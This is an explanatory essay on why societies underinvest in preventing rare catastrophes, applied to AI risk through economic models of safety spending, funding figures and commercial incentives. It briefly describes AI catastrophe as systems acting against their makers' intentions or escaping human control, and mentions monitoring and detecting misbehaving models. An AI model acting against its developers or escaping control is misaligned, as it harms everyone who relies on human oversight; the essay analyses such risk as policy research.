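# What catastrophe-neglect theory predicts about society's response to AI risk

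## What catastrophe-neglect theory claims

Catastrophe-neglect theory is a convenient name for work in economics, psychology and political science on why societies do so little to prevent rare, very large disasters. It has no founder and no agreed set of axioms. Economists contributed the idea that everyone benefits from protection against a worldwide disaster, whether or not they helped pay for it. Psychologists studied how people judge dangers they have never experienced, and political scientists studied what voters and officials stand to gain from prevention. The usual cases are asteroid strikes, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and artificial intelligence is a newer addition. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) includes it with solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics among the risks that economists may be overlooking.

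### When too little effort is neglect

Catastrophe neglect means putting less effort into preventing a very large disaster than its expected harm would justify. Expected harm is the disaster's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year. It kills nobody in almost every year, but a society that made no effort to prevent it would be neglecting it.

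Putting a price on the damage is harder. Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, estimated it in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and Jonathan Wiener's 2005 review of the book works through the calculation. Posner counted the six billion people then alive, added another six billion for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000, which makes human extinction a loss of $600 trillion. On that figure, removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be worth $600 million a year. Posner deliberately chose a low value per life to show that precautions are worthwhile even on conservative assumptions. US regulators used about $7 million per life at the time, and Wiener points out that at that rate the living alone would be worth $42 quadrillion. That is 70 times Posner's total, before considering any disagreement about the probability of extinction.

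A society can also spend too much on preventing catastrophes. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, argue that society cannot eliminate catastrophes and in many cases should not try. *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* argues that precautions against every conceivable catastrophe could together cost as much as the catastrophes themselves. Wiener saw a related problem with Posner's method, which is that the number of doomsday scenarios to consider grows without limit as the probability threshold falls. Anyone who claims that society neglects a particular danger therefore needs some reason to think that it is probable enough to justify more effort, and that more effort would reduce it. For AI, one such reason comes from the growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in which society underinvests in AI safety even on fairly conservative assumptions,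 though the results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk.

"Neglect" also covers three different failures, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. One is failing to notice a danger at all. When Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had seen the 2008 financial crisis coming, members of the British Academy wrote a letter blaming "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" (quoted in Noy and Uher).

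People may also notice a danger but give it low priority. Nuclear war is probably the clearest case. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites two 2018 surveys in which Americans estimated a nearly 50 percent chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes. Yet in mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. In the 1980s, researchers asked people why they did not name nuclear war as the most serious problem. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were a problem now.

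A government may rank a danger high and still do nothing effective about it. Nathan and Hyams (2021) observe in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* that senior officials have long accepted the science of climate change, and the open question is why they do not act decisively on it.

The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman made nearly the same distinctions for companies. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, leaders must recognise a threat, prioritise it and mobilise against it, and failure at any of these steps can allow a foreseeable disaster to happen. A poll showing widespread worry about AI would therefore rule out a failure to recognise the threat, but not a failure to prioritise it or mobilise against it.

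### Four families of explanation

The economic explanation is that a lower chance of human extinction is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it paid. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. A country that would bear a twentieth of that harm gains $500 million, so it loses money by funding the programme alone and does best if others pay. Relying on others to pay is called free-riding, and if every country does it, the programme never starts. Similar reasoning applies to whoever creates a danger. Harm to people outside the decision is an externality, and an actor who will bear a twentieth of the harm has a selfish reason to weigh only that twentieth.

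Climate change is the standard example of free-riding. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, notes that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set modest goals and left out the world's biggest polluters, and that the 2009 Copenhagen negotiations broke down. But free-riding is only a tendency. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Wiener contrasts this success with the prediction that collective goods will go unprovided.

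Psychologists start with how people judge danger. People gauge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened. Estimates going back to 1994 put the average American's risk of dying in an asteroid strike at roughly the same level as the risk of dying in a plane crash, because one large strike could kill much of the world's population. But planes crash far more often, so people see them as the greater threat, Rendall notes. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) traces the problem to people's reliance on emotional memories, which an unprecedented disaster cannot have left. The absurdity heuristic (dismissing a claim because it sounds bizarre) and normalcy bias (assuming that things will go on as they always have) also lead people to neglect such risks.

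Elected politicians might make up for all this if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US data on natural disasters and government spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 of future damage, so voters push governments away from the spending that is much better value.

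Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that found more public support for preparedness than legislators typically assume. Both findings can be true, since some politicians may misread their voters and some voters may like preparedness without voting on it.

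The last family concerns public bodies. An agency has a mission and competes for its budget, so it gains little from working on a danger outside that mission. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy, including officials in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. One international civil servant said that the World Bank and the World Health Organization "are not incentivised to look at risk", because their staff respond to mandates from member states, to the news cycle and to competitors for the same budget. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding because emergencies are seen as unpredictable. In the same interview, in late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist feared that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously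 only after something had happened. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common such incentives are, but they do show how people involved in policy see the problem. The extreme case is a mandate gap, a risk that no public body has both the duty and the power to deal with.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has combined several of these ideas under the name "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking more until together they ruin it. There are often warning signs before a shared resource collapses. Fish become scarce and prices rise, and a community has time to invent quotas and punish cheats. Wiener wrote in 2005 that the catastrophes in Posner's book may come without warning, as "a sudden, rare, annihilating event". *The tragedy of the uncommons*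 (Wiener, 2016), which sets out the idea in full, attributes the neglect of such events to three causes: the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

The unavailability heuristic is the tendency to neglect a risk because no examples of it come to mind. Governments often regulate a risk after a crisis has alarmed the public, but a disaster without precedent alarms too few people to start that process. The public tends to worry more than experts do about unusual dangers that come easily to mind. As a result, experts are the more worried group when it comes to ultra-rare catastrophes, according to a chart that Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, showed to an OECD conference.

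Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other psychologists found that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks, which Wiener acknowledged as a complication. The literature reviewed in *High impact low probability events* shows both neglect before a disaster and overreaction once people have seen vivid images of one. The chart accounts for this by treating vividness, not just rarity, as what matters. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to apply to a danger that has never occurred but that everybody has seen in films. Wiener guessed that Hollywood makes such disasters look silly.

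Mass numbing means that people's feelings about a disaster grow more slowly than the number of victims. In an experiment that Rendall describes, people rated a war with eight times the death toll of another as only twice as large, and two is the cube root of eight. If the same relation held for larger differences in death toll, which is a big extrapolation from one comparison, a disaster a thousand times deadlier would feel ten times as bad.

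Wiener and Hamilton (2025) describe a case from 1969 in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*. NASA had agreed to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts in case they brought back lunar microbes. But when the capsule landed in rough seas and began to heat up, the recovery team opened the hatch to get the crew out, which let the air inside escape. Helping three famous men in visible trouble took priority over guarding against a very small chance of harm to everyone.

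Lawsuits, fines and prison sentences restrain people who expect to face them. Underdeterrence occurs when a catastrophe would be large enough to destroy the courts or the defendant, so people don't expect to face these penalties and the penalties do little to restrain them beforehand. Wiener noted a milder version in finance, where firms that count on a bailout take bigger risks. Underdeterrence is an externality that no court can correct afterwards, and it fits the economic explanation more than the psychological one.

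A problem with learning underlies all three causes. Societies learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work when the first error leaves no one to try again. Even in disasters far short of extinction, experience prepares people mainly for what they have already been through. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area. Risk management generally reduced the damage from the later event. But when that event was much more hazardous than the earlier one, its impact was almost always higher, because levees and reservoirs weren't designed to withstand it. Two places did better, with improved governance and heavy investment. Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty is, and he builds his policy advice on it.

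### Where AI departs from the classic cases

AI catastrophe means mass death or permanent loss of human control that advanced AI brings about, either because people misuse the systems or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Like a large asteroid strike it has no precedent in human memory, and on that point the theory fits well. Other features fit less neatly:

- **Profit.** Nobody earns money from asteroids. AI is hugely profitable, which gives companies a reason to press on and perhaps also a reason to prevent harm that would ruin the business, and the economist Andrew Leigh has modelled capability and defence together.
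- **Races.** Companies and states can free-ride on each other's safety work, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, but they also compete to be first. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe slows nobody down.
- **Publicity.** AI is constantly in the news, which makes it an odd candidate for a danger that never comes to mind.
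- **Warnings from its makers.** Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, publicly warn that their own product could be catastrophic. Few industries do.
- **Nearness in time.** Rendall explains the neglect of nuclear war partly by the hope that it will come after one's own death, so that later generations pay. On short timelines, the view that AI able to do nearly all human work will arrive within years, the people making the decisions are themselves at risk.

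Each family of explanation still yields a prediction about AI, and each prediction could turn out false.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention is a global public good | Companies and countries spend less on safety than they would jointly choose, and use rivals as a reason to hold back less | Costly safety measures that one company or country takes alone, or binding agreements that last |
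| Minds discount what they have never seen | Most people dismiss AI catastrophe until something like it happens, and experts worry more than the public | Widespread public concern before any disaster |
| Voters reward rescue more than prevention | Politicians gain little from preventing AI catastrophe and act mainly after a visible incident | Politicians who win or lose office over AI safety before a disaster |
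| Agencies avoid risks outside their mission | Existing agencies take the pieces of AI that match their mandates, and none takes charge of catastrophe | A public body with the duty, the power and the budget to prevent it |

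## How much prevention the people now alive would want

A common explanation of catastrophe neglect is that most of the people who would lose from human extinction have not been born. They can't buy protection, so no company profits from offering it to them, and they can't vote for a government that would provide it. On this view, people alive today could neglect the danger without being foolish, because most of the loss would fall on others.

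This explanation suits dangers that are probably very far off. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that could collapse civilisation at about one in 700,000, so its victims will probably live many thousands of years from now. An AI catastrophe, if it happens, could come within decades. Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if governments prevented a disaster in 2035 that would kill at least five billion people, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would belong to Americans who were alive in 2025. On those figures, even selfish people should want a good deal of prevention.

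### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much prevention people would want, giving future generations no weight in his main calculation. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their economic activity to avoid it and lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones uses this to show that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of death, but he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

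US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, 200 times the figure Posner used. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per head (about $85,000).

In the model, one person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption, *c*, and spending on prevention, *x*. There is a single risk of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises and comes due after a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

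u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × V

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life once the danger has passed, and β is a discount for having to wait. Extinction wipes out the second term. At the best choice, a dollar moved from consumption to prevention gains exactly as much as it loses:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction that a dollar of consumption would have brought. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(*c*) × *c* gives Jones's main formula, in which *s* is the share of income that goes to prevention:

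s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses a low value of 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending throughout the period lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. He puts the risk at 1 percent over two decades. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP.

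Jones called spending at least 1.8 percent "likely optimal" in his January 2025 draft, but softened this to "could be optimal" in the March version. The softer wording is better because he has no data to support the 0.01 and says only that it seems plausible.

### What drives the numbers

For fuller estimates, Jones replaced the 0.01 with an assumption about how risk responds to spending. In his baseline case, prevention can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If the danger arrives after ten years, as the baseline assumes, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for that decade. This adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP, and the risk afterward is still 0.67 percent.

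Almost all of the jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from effectiveness. In the baseline solution it is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious figure, while the remaining risk and the value of life are both somewhat lower than in the simple formula. The January and March versions give the same results when Jones changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Optimal spending (percent of GDP a year) |
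|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Prevention can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also worked out that the best choice is to spend nothing when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years until the danger arrives (10), and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent would lower it to 0.3, and spending that was a fifth as effective would lower it to 0.6.

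Since nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2 percent. Average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, in 65.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of runs fell in between, so the model almost never supports a small prevention budget. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

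In the published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still claims that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) reports the 8 percent average and the one-third of runs with no spending, so Jones stood by both after publication. But the ranges in the simulations are guesses, so the average is not an estimate of how much spending is justified. The more general finding, that a 1 percent risk of everyone dying justifies spending large sums if money can reduce the risk, still holds.

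Other economists have questioned that "if," including Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who put question marks over the 0.01 in his slides. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he also asks whether anyone can separate prevention from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. He doubts the expert surveys that Jones cites, in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, and quotes critics who say that people worried about extinction wrote the questions. This objection is somewhat weaker against Jones's baseline of 1 percent, which is well below the survey answers.

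Prevention seems to require much less sacrifice in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models an AI company that divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and customers. In one scenario, the company starts with a 25 percent chance of losing control of its AI. It can cut that to 14 percent by moving computing power from customers to safety research, which would deprive customers of about two months' worth of AI services. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Gan's inputs, like Jones's, are judgements about risk, so the comparison mainly shows how much reasonable guesses about effectiveness can differ.

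Chevalier instead questioned Jones's value of life. She looked at what the United States spends on protection against asteroids, which could also cause mass death. By her rough estimate, the country spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Putting her figure into Jones's baseline lowers the product from 3 to 0.3, so the best choice would be to spend nothing on AI risk.

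Chevalier's figure is not a straightforward measure of what Americans want. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60 percent of respondents said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they may struggle to judge whether spending on a very unlikely event is adequate. If the second explanation is right, low spending on asteroids is itself a case of neglect, and using it as evidence that neglect of AI is reasonable would be circular.

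### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a growth model. They use published risk estimates, mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

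Shulman and Thornley next list measures that the US government could fund, such as better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

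The weak point is again the estimate of the measures' effectiveness. The tenth of a percentage point is the pair's judgement, which they defend by asking readers to picture a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems a low bar for the full list. The estimate is less informative about AI, because most of the $400 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance work.

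Shulman and Thornley also make a political argument for cost-benefit analysis. Some philosophers hold that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. A government that acted on that view would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and it would soon lose their support. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens would pay roughly what protection is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk almost as much.

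### What people would risk for faster growth

These calculations estimate how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that it is coming. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones considered whether to develop AI at all, weighing faster growth against existential risk. In the main thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

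How much prevention people would want depends on how quickly they tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same satisfaction, they should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction, according to Jones's 2025 summary of the results. If satisfaction levels off, as it does under the more cautious assumptions economists often use, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more and would lose a great deal by dying.

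But AI might also cure diseases. If it halved death rates, even the cautious people in Jones's model would accept a 25 percent risk, whether or not they discounted the future. For someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so only the total chance of death matters.

*The Economics of p(doom)* is more cautious. In its model, a planner acting for all of humanity might refuse to develop AI that can do all human work if the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero, unless satisfaction from consumption can grow without limit. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the same two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2025), also find a reason why fear of extinction might make people do less to prevent it. They start from the familiar point that people who may die soon prefer to consume now. Families are partly insured against individual deaths, because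 a parent who dies can leave children behind, but nothing insures them against everyone dying at once. In the paper's formula, a family line that is neither growing nor shrinking discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. The greater the risk, the less the family values anything whose benefits come later, including prevention.

This effect is probably small at the risks Jones considers. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly discount rate, which Growiec and Prettner note is commonly about 5 percent in economic models. Their formula also treats the risk as fixed. In Jones's model, where spending lowers the risk, doubling the risk raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP.

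### How soon the danger might come

All of this assumes that the people deciding will still be alive when the danger arrives. Forecasts of when that will be vary widely, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects forecast dates for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They range from 2027, in two well-known scenarios, to 2047, in a survey of AI researchers. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026.

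The Forecasting Research Institute's report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

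Even those dates fall within most people's lifetimes. Jones assumes that a typical 40-year-old American will live another 40 years, until about 2065. So the argument based on the interests of people now alive doesn't depend on short timelines, though they strengthen it. It is weaker for older people, since someone who was 70 in 2026 would be 94 in 2050 and could still reasonably hope to leave the problem to others.

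How much prevention people want may depend more on what they expect than on what is likely. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), in which Anthropic compared its own staff with the US public, found that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39 percent of US adults did, though the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. People who think powerful AI is a long way off may treat its dangers as Americans in the 1980s treated nuclear war, as a worry for later. But Anthropic's staff differ from the public in many other ways, so the gap can't show whether expecting powerful AI sooner would change anyone's views on policy. An experiment that randomly assigned people different forecasts and then asked what they wanted from government would be a much better test.

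### What governments, donors and companies spend

Public spending on AI safety is small. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, gives its AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and needs at least $26 million a year, according to the think tank IFP. The British institute also runs an international research programme on keeping AI under control, with over £27 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

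Donors spend more. The rows of the grant platform Manifund's table of main funders add up to about $570 million in 2025, over 70 percent of it from Coefficient Giving, and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. An earlier version of the table, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, listed an expected $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy in 2026, and the later one lists $200 million.

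| | Per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | about $15 million | 0.00005% |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | 0.0003% |
| Donors worldwide, 2025 | about $570 million | 0.002% |
| Donors worldwide, 2026 (expected) | about $1.85 billion | 0.006% |
| AI work on Shulman and Thornley's list | up to $1 billion | 0.003% |
| Jones: "straightforward to justify" | $100 billion | 0.3% |
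| Jones: justified in most scenarios | $310 billion | 1% |
| Jones: average of the simulations | about $2.5 trillion | 8.1% |

The companies' spending on safety is the largest unknown. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. Gan's model assumes that a company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. If 5 percent were typical of the whole industry, companies' safety spending would reach 1 percent of US GDP only when total AI investment reached 20 percent of GDP. Lashkari put that investment at about 1 percent of GDP in 2025.

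More money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, who could together give away about $37 billion a year, according to a projection described by the technology site TNW. Even if they spent all of it on AI safety, which nobody expects, it would be about an eighth of Jones's 1 percent. The sum also depends on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the money is supposed to make safer.

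The donors and the two government bodies together spend less than a hundredth of Jones's 1 percent. If companies also put 5 percent of their AI investment, at its 2025 level, into safety, the total would be about a twentieth of Jones's figure. Spending looks adequate compared with Shulman and Thornley's list, since donors alone expect to spend more than the $1 billion a year that its AI items would cost. The benchmarks differ because Shulman and Thornley priced particular projects, whereas Jones asked when the next dollar would stop being worth spending. It isn't clear that AI safety researchers could use $310 billion a year.

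Spending may also be the wrong measure of prevention. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid-19 was activity they gave up, and the equivalent for AI would be slower development. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks a drastic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, but writes in *I think we will be ok* that "that ain't happening" because AI is worth too much.

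### What could still explain the neglect

The absence of future people can't explain much of the neglect of prevention. Jones gives them no weight and still finds that a large amount of prevention is justified, and Shulman and Thornley's list of measures passes a cost-benefit test that counts only the benefits to living Americans. The absence of future people still has some force as an explanation for older people. It also has some force in the choice between faster growth and safety, where parents who care about their descendants have a reason to fear extinction more than their own deaths.

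Free-riding has to explain more of the neglect, but not all of it. Removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. That gives the country reason to pay for cheap measures whatever other countries do. It should certainly provide the $11 million that separates the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from its minimum budget. When a government leaves such a small gap, it is more likely because officials doubt the danger, voters don't reward them for preventing it, or no agency sees prevention as its job.

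Free-riding is a much better explanation for the neglect of expensive measures, especially slowing AI development. Jones's model has one decision-maker for everyone, whereas a country that slows its own AI development still faces the risk from everybody else's. If a country acting alone could remove a tenth of the danger instead of half, Jones's product would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the country would do best to spend nothing, even though all countries together would gain from spending a great deal. Shulman and Thornley give a similar example of a $1 trillion measure that the United States couldn't justify by itself but that a group of countries could. Companies have an even stronger incentive to free-ride, because they bear only a small fraction of the harm they might cause. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and using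 the revenue to subsidise safety.

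## How commercial value changes the incentive to prevent harm

Searching for asteroids costs taxpayers a little but doesn't threaten anyone's sales, so a society that neglects it does so because too few people care to pay for it. By contrast, AI has customers, shareholders and suppliers who gain as systems become more capable, and some of the abilities they pay for also make the systems more dangerous. These groups therefore have an interest in the development of more dangerous systems, and sometimes in resisting measures that would slow it down.

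If commercial value affects the incentive to prevent harm as much as economists expect, AI companies should put most of their money into capability, pay for safety work that protects their own customers, and spend too little on work that protects everyone else. Sustained spending to protect outsiders, despite a significant loss of revenue, would count against the theory.

### Leigh's framework

Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, set out the problem in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which the Australian Treasury published. He treats the probability of extinction, π, as depending on two things:

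π = π(A, D)

The probability rises with dangerous capability, A, and falls with defensive capacity, D. For AI, Leigh's A includes more powerful models, greater autonomy, stronger hacking skills and faster AI-assisted research. His D includes alignment research (making systems pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), testing, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow deployment when there are warning signs.

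Effort on prevention, M, can work through either of them:

dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D × ∂D/∂M)

The first term is the risk that society removes by holding back dangerous capability, and the second is the risk it removes by strengthening defences. The first term is close to zero for asteroids, because people don't create the hazard. Both terms matter for AI, and Leigh argues that private incentives are skewed in both. Whoever builds a capability gains profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of a better defence goes to rivals and future generations, who don't pay for it.

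Suppose a company can afford one of two projects, each costing $100 million. One makes its model better at working alone, which brings in $300 million of sales and adds $400 million of expected harm to outsiders. The other develops a new method, which rivals can copy, for detecting misbehaving models. It removes $400 million of expected harm worldwide, and the company's share of that benefit is $40 million. The company would make $200 million on the first project and lose $60 million on the second, so it chooses the first, even if it has assessed the danger carefully and correctly. Society as a whole loses $200 million on the first project and would have gained $300 million on the second.

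Many such decisions together skew what gets invented. Leigh writes that markets are good at rewarding "gains in the mean" and worse at pricing "losses in the tail", meaning rare, very large losses. He is concerned about the mix of innovation, and whether A grows much faster than D, but doesn't conclude that innovation should stop.

Leigh doesn't estimate how large the skew is, and the two quantities are harder to separate in practice than in his formula. He notes that faster DNA synthesis helps both vaccine designers and people who want to make a pathogen. AI poses the same difficulty, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some respects and much easier to sell.

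### The size of the stake

Anthropic's public share sale in 2026 gives an unusually detailed view of how much money is involved. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune). That quarter's revenue was about 30 times what donors worldwide gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

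Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue like the third would bring in $68 billion, less than the commitments due in the next year. The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, so it isn't short of cash. But commitments on this scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing, and a company that has made them has much more to lose from a long pause than it did a year or two earlier.

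Investors have a similar stake. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO on 19 November 2026, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, and its share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion, up from about $60 billion in early 2025.

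Leigh worries about some of the plans behind these valuations. He suggests limiting recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of AI systems designs the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, concludes from the prospectus that this loop is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is a critic's interpretation, but it shows how a safety proposal can conflict with the reason people bought the shares.

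### When the harm is larger than the company

The threat of lawsuits should make companies careful, but it works less well when the harm exceeds the company's value. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, society's expected loss is $500 billion. The owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, or 1 percent of the company's value, because limited liability means they can lose only what their shares are worth.

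| | If the disaster happens | Expected loss at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $50 trillion | $500 billion |
| The company's owners | at most $500 billion | at most $5 billion |

The owners bear at most a hundredth of the loss, a fraction equal to the company's value divided by the harm. This fraction doesn't depend on how probable the harm is, so better evidence of danger would raise the owners' expected loss and society's in the same proportion.

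If a safety measure cost $10 billion and halved the risk, it would be worth $250 billion to society but only $2.5 billion to the owners, so they would turn it down. They would also expect to gain from releasing a model that carried the full risk if it added more than $5 billion to profits. Since they can lose no more than $500 billion, they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

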